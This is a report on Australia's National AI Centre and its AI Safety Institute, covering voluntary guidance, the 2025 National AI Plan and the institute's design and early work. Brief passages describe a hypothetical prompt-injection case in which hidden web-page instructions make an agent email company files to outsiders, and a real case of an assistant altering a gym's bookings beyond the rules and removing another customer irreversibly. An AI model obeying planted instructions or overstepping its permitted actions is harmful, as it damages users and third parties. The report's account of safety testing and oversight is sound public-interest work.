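# Australia's National AI Centre and the Australian AI Safety Institute Announced in 2025

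## The National AI Centre and the promise of a safety institute, 2021 to October 2025

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources houses two bodies that specialise in artificial intelligence. The National AI Centre (NAIC), set up in 2021, helps businesses and not-for-profits adopt AI, mostly by publishing voluntary guidance. Australia's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government announced on 25 November 2025, analyses and tests new AI models and helps regulators and other agencies respond to the risks. For four years Australia had only the centre, and a campaign grew for a body that would work on AI safety.

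### A centre for business

The Morrison government launched the centre in December 2021, according to Electronics Online's *Aus Govt launches National Artificial Intelligence Centre* (2021). It placed the centre inside Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, the national science agency, as part of a $124.1 million AI Action Plan. Its purpose was commercial. In the department's *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*, then science minister Melissa Price presented the centre as a way to connect businesses, especially small and medium firms, with AI expertise. The department promised "trusted, secure and responsible" AI in the release but did not use the words "safety" or "risk". The first director, Stela Solar, was previously Microsoft's global director of sales and strategy for AI products.

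The centre later took up responsible use and created the Responsible AI Network, a group of companies, universities and public agencies. IDM's *Guide on How to Implement Responsible AI* reported that the network's first major publication was a handbook on putting responsible AI into practice, which the centre released with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body. The centre moved from CSIRO to the department on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*, but kept the same clients. It publishes its tools on AI.gov.au and refers small businesses to AI Adopt Centres, which help them get started.

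### Ten guardrails, then six practices

Two months after the move, on 5 September 2024, the department published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which set out ten practices it called guardrails. An organisation that follows them sets up accountability for its AI, manages the risks, protects its data, and tests systems before and after launch. It keeps a human able to intervene, tells people when they are dealing with AI, and lets them challenge the outcome. It also shares information along the supply chain, keeps records that an outsider could check, and consults the people its systems affect. The department wrote mainly for "deployers", organisations that use AI or supply it as part of a service, because most Australian businesses that use AI fall into this group. The department left the harder guidance for developers to a later version. The department's *The 10 guardrails* states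 that the standard "does not create new legal duties".

Alongside the voluntary standard, the government opened consultation on a separate proposal for ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, according to IT Brief's *Australia launches new AI safety standard with mandatory guardrails*. Nine closely matched the voluntary ones, and the tenth would have required conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules. The department explained in *Introduction to the standard* that it intended the voluntary standard to show businesses what a future law might look like, but the government left the mandatory guardrails out of its National AI Plan of December 2025.

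On 21 October 2025, the centre replaced the standard with *Guidance for AI Adoption* (National AI Centre, 2025), after industry had asked for something clearer and simpler. The guidance condenses the ten guardrails into six practices for developers as well as deployers. It has a short version for organisations that are starting out and a detailed one for those with larger or riskier systems.

A fictional company from the older standard is a convenient way to see what the practices involve. In the department's *Applying and adopting the standard through examples*, NewCo has 50 employees, a turnover of $3.5 million and a product launch coming up, and it wants a chatbot to handle customers' questions about deliveries, returns and discount codes. Under the six practices it would go about it roughly like this:

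1. Decide who is accountable. NewCo names a senior person, say the head of sales, as the owner of its AI governance and writes a short AI policy, for which the centre supplies a template.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly. It works out which customers the chatbot might mislead or treat unfairly, and gives them a way to complain and get a mistake put right.
3. Measure and manage risks. It screens the chatbot for risk. The centre counts a bot that answers simple questions in business hours, with a staff member watching, as low-risk; one that runs day and night without oversight and takes on harder questions needs more care.
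4. Share essential information. It enters the chatbot in a register of its AI systems and tells customers that they are not talking to a person.
5. Test and monitor. It asks the supplier for proof of testing, tries the bot on its own discount codes before launch, and keeps checking afterwards.
6. Maintain human control. It makes sure that somebody on staff can pause the bot or switch it off, and knows when to.

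The department uses a story about a company called NewCo to show why precautions are worth taking. In the careless version, NewCo buys an off-the-shelf chatbot and has it running within a week. The bot starts offering discounts above the agreed rate, and only to customers who give their gender as male. NewCo receives thousands of complaints and may have breached consumer, privacy and discrimination law. In the careful version, NewCo tests the bot on a planned promotion, finds the bias, and decides to let only its own staff use the system for now.

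The careless NewCo's legal risk comes from ordinary law, which applies with or without the guidance. Nobody inspects or penalises a firm for skipping the six practices. It is hard to know how many firms follow such advice, but the centre sponsored one attempt to find out, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). According to the law firm Maddocks, its main result was that 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, while 29 per cent had put responsible practices in place. The survey covered organisations with 20 or more employees, so it missed the smallest firms, which presumably do worse. It also predates the October guidance, so it cannot show whether firms follow it.

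A second limit matters more for what came later. NewCo can check how the chatbot handles its discount codes, but it has no means of checking the large model underneath, for instance whether a determined user could get instructions for a cyberattack out of it. Under the guidance, NewCo asks the supplier for evidence, and the supplier may well be a reseller who must ask someone else. The centre does not test a model itself at any point in the chain.

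### From Bletchley to Seoul

Other governments had started to do that kind of testing. In November 2023, Australia joined the European Union and 27 countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom was setting up an AI safety institute, with researchers and engineers who would evaluate leading companies' models during development. The department's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* describes Australia's part as sharing expertise with the British institute, and contains no plan for an Australian one.

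The industry and science minister, Ed Husic, had to defend that almost at once. In the department's *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Lane asked why Australia was taking so long to act. Husic replied that while the United States and the UK were setting up institutes, Australia had established a responsible AI network, the National AI Centre's, through CSIRO. The comparison was weak, since a forum where organisations share good practice is different from a laboratory that examines unreleased models. Husic seems to have partly conceded this when he told Lane that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that governments could not let companies mark their own homework.

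Six months later, on 21 May 2024, Australia, nine other countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, on which the campaign for an institute would rest. In the department's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" among themselves to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". A country could meet those terms with a university research programme. Campaigners have since described the declaration as a commitment to create an institute, which is stronger than its wording. The statement that ministers issued the next day allows the same alternatives. After the summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) undertook only that Australia would join the planned international network of institutes, with the department coordinating.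 The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in Sydney, also described the 2024 commitment as one to join the network.

The campaigners' press release of 14 May 2025, carried in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), said that Husic had promised an institute at the summit. He may have done so in person, but nothing in the signed documents amounts to a promise.

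Whether or not Australia had promised a safety institute, it did not have one, while the UK, the United States and Japan did. In *Horizon 2* (2025), an August 2025 submission to the Department of Home Affairs, the charity Good Ancestors counted Australia as the only Seoul signatory without an institute, though that count depends on what qualifies as one. The submission's other comparison is clearer: only Australia and Kenya, among the participants in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had no institute.

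Australia took part in the network's work in the meantime, though it had no standing team for it. For a joint exercise on testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources drew on CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, the security firm Mileva and the University of New South Wales. They contributed to Singapore-led tests for leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and to British-led cybersecurity tests.

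### The case for an institute

Much of the public argument before November 2025 came from one group of connected people. Good Ancestors, a charity, helped to organise Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group of experts and supporters. Greg Sadler was the charity's chief executive and the campaign group's spokesperson. He also wrote the main articles on the subject in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank. The charity, the campaign group and the articles presented largely the same case, so they are not three independent findings.

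That case centred on who was responsible for AI risks. In *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), Sadler and a co-author accepted that existing regulators had most of these risks under control. The Therapeutic Goods Administration could deal with AI in medical devices, and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority with AI in aircraft. But general-purpose models belong to no single sector, and no agency was responsible for understanding or addressing what such models might do. The article was partly a reply to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which wanted work on mandatory guardrails to pause until somebody had analysed where existing rules fell short. Sadler answered that Good Ancestors had now done some of that analysis.

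Good Ancestors surveyed 64 specialists in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law, asking them to rate five threats using a method from the UK's National Risk Assessment. They estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that, within five years, AI would give people access to dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons or advanced cyberattacks and thereby cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia, defined as more than nine deaths or $20 million in losses. For loss of control over an AI system, they estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance and a median severity of "catastrophic", defined as over 1,000 deaths. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93 per cent of the specialists thought current government measures were inadequate.

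These numbers deserve little weight as forecasts because they are opinions about events with almost no track record, gathered by an organisation that was campaigning for a particular answer. The argument about responsibility does not depend on them, because anyone can check whether any of the listed regulators is in charge of general-purpose models.

It is less clear whether an institute would fill the gap. Good Ancestors asked for a "technical, not regulatory, body", which could supply the understanding but could not compel a company to do anything, so an institute alone would meet half of the complaint. The charity's next recommendation was an Australian AI Act, with transparency rules for leading developers and a power to require compliance with international standards.

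Sadler had a political reason for putting the institute first. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (April 2025) reports that an American technology lobby whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had complained to President Trump about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI. A law might therefore weaken Australia's position in trade negotiations. An institute carried no such risk, and it would make the country less dependent on others for technical knowledge of AI safety. Sadler feared that a partner could one day use that dependence as leverage. An institute would also give Australia a say in international discussions. This last point is the least persuasive, since Australia already belonged to the network and took part in its tests. The worry about dependence is better founded, because without its own evaluators the government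 had to trust the findings of foreign institutes or the claims of the companies themselves.

The campaign also appealed to the centre's goal of getting more people to use AI. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, an open letter of March 2025 compared AI with aviation and blamed Australians' reluctance to adopt AI on the lack of a framework to assure them it was safe. Good Ancestors cited University of Melbourne research which found that half of Australians used AI regularly but only 36 per cent were willing to trust it. The research is good evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show that a testing body, whose work most people would never hear of, would overcome it.

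Politicians were slow to respond. In August 2024 Australians for AI Safety, backed by more than 40 experts, called for an institute in a submission to an inquiry (Australians for AI Safety, 2024). Its scorecard days before the May 2025 federal election gave the Greens a tick and both Labor and the Coalition question marks, as reproduced in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After Labor was re-elected, the group sent its letter to the new ministers, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, on Ayres's first day in the industry portfolio.

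Support also came from outside this circle. Information Age reported that the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had asked for an institute before the government announced one. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, had said that Australia "desperately" needed one. It probably helped that the campaigners were asking for a body that would test and advise but have no power over any company.

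## The announcement and the National AI Plan, November and December 2025

The government responded to the campaign in two steps. On 25 November 2025 Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. On 2 December they released the National AI Plan, the government's AI strategy, and gave the institute a central place in it. Reports often treat the two as one event. Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025), for example, introduces the institute as part of the plan. The gap matters because anyone who praised the institute on 25 November did so before the government had confirmed that it was dropping mandatory guardrails, although the press had already reported that it would not write a dedicated AI law.

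### An institute, announced during AI Week

The announcement fell in National AI Week, which the National AI Centre hosts. Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the new body would assess what emerging AI systems can do, warn the rest of government about risks, advise where laws needed updating, and publish research. They named the centre as one of its partners. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia establishes new institute to strengthen AI safety* (2025) adds that the institute would give guidance to businesses and the public through "established channels", including the centre.

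At a press conference the same day (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*), Ayres said the institute would operate from his department, test and monitor AI models, and be running "early in 2026". Asked about the budget, he said only that it would have enough "to do its job properly" and told reporters to wait for the Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook, the December budget update. The ministers instead gave the figure, $29.9 million, a week later with the plan.

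Both ministers said the institute fulfilled a commitment that Australia had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The documents signed there allowed other kinds of institution, so the ministers were adopting the campaigners' version of events. This presumably suited them, because they could then describe a late start as keeping a promise.

Charlton also preferred an institute to legislation because, he said, rules made today would "unquestionably be out of date" within six or twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning. That is a fair objection to a law that names particular models or techniques. It is weaker against the mandatory guardrails, because the centre was recommending much the same practices to businesses that week, and nobody in government suggested they would be out of date within a year.

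The ministers' release caused some confusion by saying that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, Dudley-Nicholson's story for the news agency AAP, accordingly described a body that would make sure businesses did not break the rules, and its picture caption called the institute a "national watchdog". That was a reasonable reading, but not what the government intended. The plan's safety chapter, published a week later, says more narrowly that the institute will "support existing regulators with independent advice" so that they can secure compliance.

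### Who welcomed the institute, and on what terms

The campaigners welcomed the announcement. Greg Sadler said in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) that a world-leading institute would give Australia "the technical expertise to understand advanced AI". Toby Walsh, who had described the need for an institute as desperate, responded "Bravo!", according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*.

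The campaign group quoted two University of Queensland researchers who expressed caution. Michael Noetel was mainly concerned about leadership. He said other parts of government already dealt with current AI risks and with adoption, so the institute needed a head who worked on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and who had "credibility in Silicon Valley". This mattered because the institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. Alexander Saeri wanted enough money to hire scarce specialists and pay for the computing power that testing requires. He also wanted a mission statement centred on frontier risks, because an institute that took on every problem AI causes might neglect the ones "likely to cause severe or even catastrophic harm".

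Noetel had also led a survey in which 90 per cent of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks. Only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to make AI safe. The 90 per cent figure probably overstates the institute's effect on trust, since it is easy to approve of a hypothetical safety body.

The UTS Human Technology Institute hoped for something different. Its co-director Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, spoke about scams, deepfakes and Robodebt, the unlawful automated scheme through which the government had raised false welfare debts. He thought Robodebt showed that government itself needed technical expertise. Nicholas Davis, the other co-director, expected the safety institute to give businesses practical guidance, which was already the National AI Centre's job, and insisted that it remain "independent from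 vested interests". Saeri and Davis both welcomed the announcement, but an institute doing the work Saeri described would have little time for the work Davis expected.

Industry and the professions raised few objections. Microsoft's national security officer in Australia, Mark Anderson, told AAP that independent expert advice would be critical to making effective AI rules. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) had recommended an institute in a report the week before. In ATSE's *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), chief executive Kylie Walker called the announcement "an important first step". She wanted regional "AI factories" and more trained people to follow.

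Joseph Mitchell, assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), used almost the same words for a different purpose. He told Information Age that the institute was a first step towards making AI models, including those developed overseas, comply with Australian laws and standards. He had in mind creative workers whose material AI companies had used without permission. The only sharp criticism came from the opposition's industry spokesperson, Alex Hawke, who said that the announcement "does not make up for Labor's dithering" and warned that AI must not become a "trojan horse" for union interference in workplaces.

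### Where the plan puts each body

Ayres and Charlton launched the plan at a meeting place for local technology enthusiasts in Parramatta, in Charlton's western Sydney electorate. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) has three goals: capture the opportunities, spread the benefits, and keep Australians safe. Each goal has three actions under it.

The centre appears under two of the plan's goals. Under Action 4, "Scale AI adoption", the department describes it as the government's lead body for helping industry benefit economically from AI, and gives it the $17 million AI Adopt Program, which offers tailored help to small and medium firms. Under Action 8, "Promote responsible practices", the department relies on the centre's six practices and its newer voluntary guide, *Being clear about AI-generated content*. For instance, a shop that makes its product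 pictures with AI could label them visibly, embed a watermark, and record their origin in the file's metadata. The department also promises an online platform for the centre's guidance, training and examples.

The institute falls only under the plan's safety goal, mainly Action 7, "Mitigate harms". *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, divides the institute's mission between "upstream AI risks", which arise from a model's capabilities and how it was built and trained, and "downstream AI harms", which people suffer when somebody uses a system. A model's ability to write working malware would be an upstream risk, and a pensioner's loss to an AI-written scam would be a downstream harm. The institute is to produce its own technical findings on upstream risks, while on downstream harms it mostly helps others by passing information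 between ministers, departments and regulators. It also works with foreign institutes under Action 9, "Partner on global norms".

The institute's mission includes frontier risks but does not give them the priority Saeri had asked for. The department expects Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police to continue their own efforts against "the most serious risks posed by AI". Ayres widened the job further on launch day, when a journalist asked about algorithms that spread extremism. He replied in *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney* that the institute would also watch social media, together with the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.

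### Existing law instead of an AI Act

MinterEllison's briefing for company leaders, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, reports that under the plan Australia would have no standalone AI Act and the government would not impose the guardrails it had proposed in 2024. Ed Husic, Ayres's predecessor, had wanted such an act and kept arguing for one after losing the portfolio.

The government chose to rely on laws that are largely "technology-neutral", meaning they apply whatever tool somebody uses. Consumer law, for example, would apply to a company's chatbot. Each regulator keeps responsibility for AI in its own field and reports any gap in the law to the institute. If the Therapeutic Goods Administration found that people were getting diagnoses from a general-purpose chatbot that its medical device rules do not cover, it would tell the institute. The institute could study the model and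 inform ministers and other agencies, and the government would then decide whether to change the law.

On launch day, Ayres justified this arrangement by saying that Australian law already applied to AI and that leaving responsibility with existing agencies made it clear who had to act. The plan offers some evidence for the first claim. A Treasury review had found that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as buyers of anything else, and had identified only minor points to clarify.

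Critics thought existing laws would not adequately cover newer systems. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist quoted in the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025), compared the plan's approach to trying "to regulate drones with road rules". She was referring to AI agents, which can book flights or move money without checking with the user. Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025) collected comments from more than 30 academics, including Dana McKay of RMIT University. McKay said the law needs a clear way to decide who is responsible if an agent's decision breaks consumer law or leads to a bad medical outcome. She added that, under existing law, the people who know least about the technology may have to prove harm. She nevertheless welcomed the plan's end to special treatment for technology companies.

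Others in the same collection also defended the choice. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia argued that it is nearly impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without catching ordinary software. The OECD definition that the department uses in the plan somewhat supports him, since it covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. But the definition matters less if a law covers only high-risk uses, as the mandatory guardrails would have done. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, liked the idea of auditing existing law first and building on the values already in it, such as those behind discrimination and privacy law.

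Her argument assumes that Parliament will close the gaps once somebody finds them. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney doubted that it would. He too welcomed the principle of amending existing laws, but saw "very little political appetite" for doing so, even where change was already government policy. Treasury had consulted on new competition rules in 2024 but had not published the submissions. *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, by the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), listed other unfinished reforms, including privacy, copyright and automated decisions by government. They called the decision on guardrails a "major reversal", but said it made sense if the government's first aim was to attract investment in data centres.

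Nicholls's objection is the most damaging because it takes the government's approach as given and concerns only whether the government will carry it out. The department wrote in the plan that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary. Asked at the launch what would trigger an intervention, Ayres named no threshold and said monitoring was a matter for the institute and other agencies.

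A journalist also asked whether the law could keep up now that the guardrails were "effectively removed". Ayres answered that the centre had released guardrails for business, though "not mandatory guardrails". The centre had stopped using the word "guardrails" six weeks earlier. He added that the institute would "monitor the adoption of guardrails". That task would have linked the two bodies closely, with the institute checking whether firms followed the centre's advice, but the department left it out of the mission it published that day.

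### Reactions to the plan

The Business Council of Australia's *National AI Plan an important step forward* listed both the institute and the decision against a standalone AI Act among the council's proposals that the government had adopted. The council's remaining concern was workplace law, and its chief executive, Bran Black, wanted a full analysis of existing protections before anyone extended them. He thought the institute could support responsible adoption "without heavy-handed or duplicative regulation".

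The unions had different expectations of the institute. According to ACTU's *AI Plan puts workers at the centre* (2025), Mitchell expected it to help hold technology companies accountable and ensure that their products complied with Australian law "before being placed on the market". The safety chapter does not require companies to show the institute a product before selling it. Black's expectation was much closer to the plan on this point, but the department's promises to consult workers were more favourable to the unions. The opposition noticed those promises, and O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) said in *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions* that the plan had been "written by unions, for unions".

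Technology companies and professional bodies talked mostly about skills and investment. Damian Kassabgi, chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, expected "key practical outcomes", including a training partnership and clarity on copyright, according to Capital Brief's *National AI plan has ‘a lot of detail to be worked out’*. Microsoft's Sarah Carney praised the focus on retraining existing workers. In ACS's *Australia’s New National AI Plan* (2025), Josh Griggs, head of the Australian Computer Society, the professional body for the technology workforce, welcomed all three of the plan's goals but asked for "a greater focus on skills investment". Sunita Bose, managing director of DIGI, which represents Google, Meta and TikTok, did mention the institute, welcoming it in Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor’s National AI Plan mixed*.

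Walsh became more critical within the week. In his comment for Scimex he still called the institute "much needed", but he said the plan "lacks ambition and commitment" and asked why the government had backtracked on regulation. He argued that Australia had waited to regulate social media until it had hurt many young people, and was about to make the same mistake again. His colleague Sue Keay, who directs the University of New South Wales's AI institute, criticised the funding, saying the plan listed the right ingredients but forgot "the actual cooking". David Tuffley of Griffith University approved of the institute but found "no clear lines of regulatory power" in the plan and no consequences for companies that behaved badly.

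Digital rights groups were angrier. Tom Sulston, head of policy at Digital Rights Watch, said in the group's *Media Release* (2025) that the government had been given a great opportunity to regulate the large technology companies and had "flubbed it". He called risk plans, testing and transparency "basic demands of any technology company". Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. Its chair, John Pane, said Australia had already tried light-touch regulation in 2000 with its privacy principles, which he considered "an abject failure".

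The Greens senator David Shoebridge called the institute a "toothless tiger". Simon Kriss, who runs Sovereign Australia AI, thought the government had "landed in the right place" on regulation, but he doubted that an Australian institute could achieve much if the country bought all its AI from foreign companies that cared less about its laws.

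## How the work is divided between the two bodies

Shoebridge's "toothless tiger" was a fair description of the institute's legal position, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had planned. The department described the design in two submissions to ministers, which it later released under freedom of information law. Officials cleared the first, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), on 24 November 2025, the day before the announcement. In the second, from February 2026, the department explained to Charlton what the institute would do, what it could not do, and what it would leave to the National AI Centre.

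### A branch with four teams

The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. It is not a separate legal entity, and its staff are public servants subject to the usual rules on security and conflicts of interest.

The department gave the branch three objectives. It should help the government understand where AI is heading, help agencies and regulators respond to risks in a coordinated way, and influence how people develop, use and govern advanced AI "in line with Australia's interests". Four teams share the work:

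- Emerging AI Risks follows developments in AI and looks for early signs of trouble, whether in the models themselves or among the people they affect.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and researches what they can do and how they fail.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators on good practice, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement receives requests from the rest of government, decides which come first, and passes information back. It also follows changes in the law and keeps track of what regulators do to reduce risks.

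Only one of the four teams tests AI. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Charlton called the institute "a national testing capability", which describes that team better than the whole branch. The department planned to hire technical experts first, but much of the design is about sharing information across government, which makes sense when each regulator oversees AI in its own field.

### How findings reach the public

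The institute also gives the centre safety findings and advice on reducing risks. The centre's job, according to the February submission, is "to translate [them] into accessible industry guidance and public information".

Suppose the evaluation team found that hidden instructions on a web page could make a popular AI agent email a company's files to outsiders. The advisory team would work out which precautions help. The institute would then give technical advice to agencies and regulators, while the centre would publish guidance for businesses on its website, probably as a short list of permissions to withhold and settings to change.

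The department made the centre the "primary channel" to industry and the public because it already had contacts and places to publish. This should also spare the institute's specialists from answering business enquiries. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) divided the work the same way in its memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Under the published text, Anthropic would hold technical exchanges with the institute on AI capabilities and risks. The department named the centre as a possible partner in training and education, including for small and medium firms. The memorandum is a statement of intent and has no legal effect.

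The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, publishes its own warnings about AI agents for families and small businesses. It is also one of the institute's technical partners, according to the Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us*, so the same finding could reach a business through either the centre or the directorate.

### An adviser mistaken for a watchdog

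The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in February that the institute does not enforce the law, check whether companies follow it or run an advice service for the public. No Act of Parliament gives the institute powers of its own, so it cannot demand a company's records, order a product off the market or fine anyone.

Many people had expected more after the ministers' November promise about making AI companies comply with the law. The trade press repeated the promise in headlines such as techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. The plan's wording was narrower, but two weeks after its release the law firm Gadens still told clients that the institute was a "national watchdog" that would oversee the regulation of AI. In 2026, the news agency AAP used "watchdog" again in the headline of Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, which reported that Ayres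 had told senators the institute would give advice rather than act as a regulator.

The November promise and the February limits are consistent if another body enforces the law. A consumer regulator can take a company to court over a misleading chatbot, but it may have no staff who can show how the chatbot misleads people. The institute can supply that expertise and leave the case to the regulator. This adds to the government's ability to make companies obey the law, even though the institute has no such power itself. The ministers could have avoided the misunderstanding by mentioning the regulators in the same sentence.

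Any oversight the institute does is of regulators. The department wants it to track how they deal with AI risks and to "help ensure no risks or harms are overlooked". This partly answers Good Ancestors' complaint that no agency was responsible for general-purpose models. The responsibility is weak because the institute can point out a neglected risk but cannot make a regulator act on it. The separate regulator that the government proposed in November 2026 would enforce AI rules, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

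### Three cases

A bookkeeping firm with six staff might want an AI agent to read invoices and pay suppliers. The institute will not advise the firm, so it would turn to the National AI Centre, which wrote six practices for organisations like this. The firm would put somebody in charge, ask the vendor how it tested the agent, cap the payments the agent can make and have a person approve the large ones. It would have no official list of safe agents to consult, because neither body approves products. If the institute found a weakness in the agent's underlying model, the firm would benefit only once somebody published a warning it could understand. For a firm this size, a prompt and clear warning from the centre matters at least as much as the quality of the testing behind it.

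A regulator works much more closely with the institute. Suppose the consumer regulator hears that a new model that shops for people steers them towards more expensive products. The regulator sends a request to the Regulatory Engagement team, which decides how urgent it is. The evaluation team gives the model a few hundred shopping tasks and compares its choices with the cheapest suitable products, while the Emerging AI Risks team looks for similar complaints elsewhere. The advisory team then explains the results to the regulator, which decides whether to investigate.

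The institute can test the public version of the model, as any customer could, but it needs the company's consent to examine an unreleased version or the company's training records. It could also work with a regulator that has its own power to demand information. The memorandum with Anthropic makes consent more likely, but Anthropic could refuse a request without breaking any law.

People who suffer harm have the least contact with either body. In August 2026, following a press report, the Australian Signals Directorate described a small, real case in which someone's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

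That other customer would have to complain to the gym. For a more serious loss, where to complain would depend on the kind of harm, and responsibility for the law is also divided among ministers. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint release by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, assigned privacy reform and automated decisions by federal agencies to the Attorney-General, and a planned duty of care for AI companies to the communications minister. An assistant minister would examine consumer law on AI agents that shop. Someone whose case involved both a purchase and a leak of personal data might well need two regulators.

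Dana McKay has warned that the people who know least about the technology may have to prove harm, and her warning applies here too. The institute has the knowledge these people need but shares it with agencies rather than with them. It can still help the next person affected if a regulator reports the case and the institute notices the same thing happening elsewhere.

### Staff, testing and partners in 2026

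The department had told Ayres that in-house testing of frontier AI would be operational by 30 April 2026. It probably missed that date. In late May, ABC News reported that the institute's first general manager, Kate Conroy, had started that month, and the department said only that the institute would be "operational soon". In July, Charlton announced that the institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners" and had begun in its first month of operations. He did not name the models, and it is unclear how much of the testing was in-house.

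Conroy is a philosopher and air force reservist. She has a doctorate from Rutgers University, according to ASPI's *S. Kate Conroy*, and had advised the Queensland government on AI safety. She leads the air force's work on responsible AI and helped introduce an AI system on its Poseidon aircraft, which she described as "a helper, not a decider". The government did not announce her appointment. ABC News learned of it from two unnamed sources, and the independent senator David Pocock later asked in a Senate hearing why the public had not heard about it.

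Michael Noetel had wanted a frontier AI specialist, but Conroy's experience is in defence, government and ethics, which may help more with regulators than with AI companies. The government seems to have looked for frontier experience in the rest of the team, which Charlton said included people who had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. Professor Paul Salmon, whom Charlton called a leading international expert, was to join in July to lead research on safety science.

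Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reported that Conroy planned to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially those affecting vulnerable people. Alexander Saeri had warned against such a broad scope, and Toby Walsh told the ABC that the institute would have to choose its focus carefully.

Partners help the institute manage its broad agenda. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the UK and Canadian institutes that, according to Charlton, give the Australian institute access to their testing methods and expertise. The institute also works through the International Network, and Australia had joined the network's tests of AI agents before it had an institute. The first result to carry the institute's name was *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), published on 24 July. It is the network's guidance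 on tests that score a model's answers without direct human judgement, often by using another language model to mark them. Australia contributed through the institute, which published the guidance itself rather than through the centre, presumably because few of the centre's clients specialise in evaluating models.

The institute and CSIRO are studying alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They are researching how people can check the work of capable systems when there is too much to go through by hand or it is too difficult. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists a CSIRO report on this subject, *Epistemic safety in scalable oversight*, which the institute commissioned and published on 8 October.

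The department lists three research publications for the institute between July and October, none of which assesses a named model. The UK institute, by contrast, was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Australian institute may be giving its results to agencies privately, which would suit its design, but outsiders cannot yet judge how good its testing is.

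### The report on interacting agents

On 10 August 2026 the Australian AI Safety Institute released *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which it called its first publication. The Gradient Institute wrote the report on commission. Most existing advice covers one agent at a time, according to the Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting*. The researchers' main conclusion is that a group of agents can fail even when each agent is safe and reliable on its own. They sorted the risks by who controls the agents, because that determines who can address each risk.

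The simplest case is a single organisation that runs all the agents. In one public experiment, an agent imagined a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents mistook the file for the damaged remains of a real list and put all their effort into recovering it, although people kept telling them the list had never existed. An organisation can reduce this risk by making agents exchange information in fixed formats, using several different models so that they don't share the same blind spots, and saving earlier states that it can restore.

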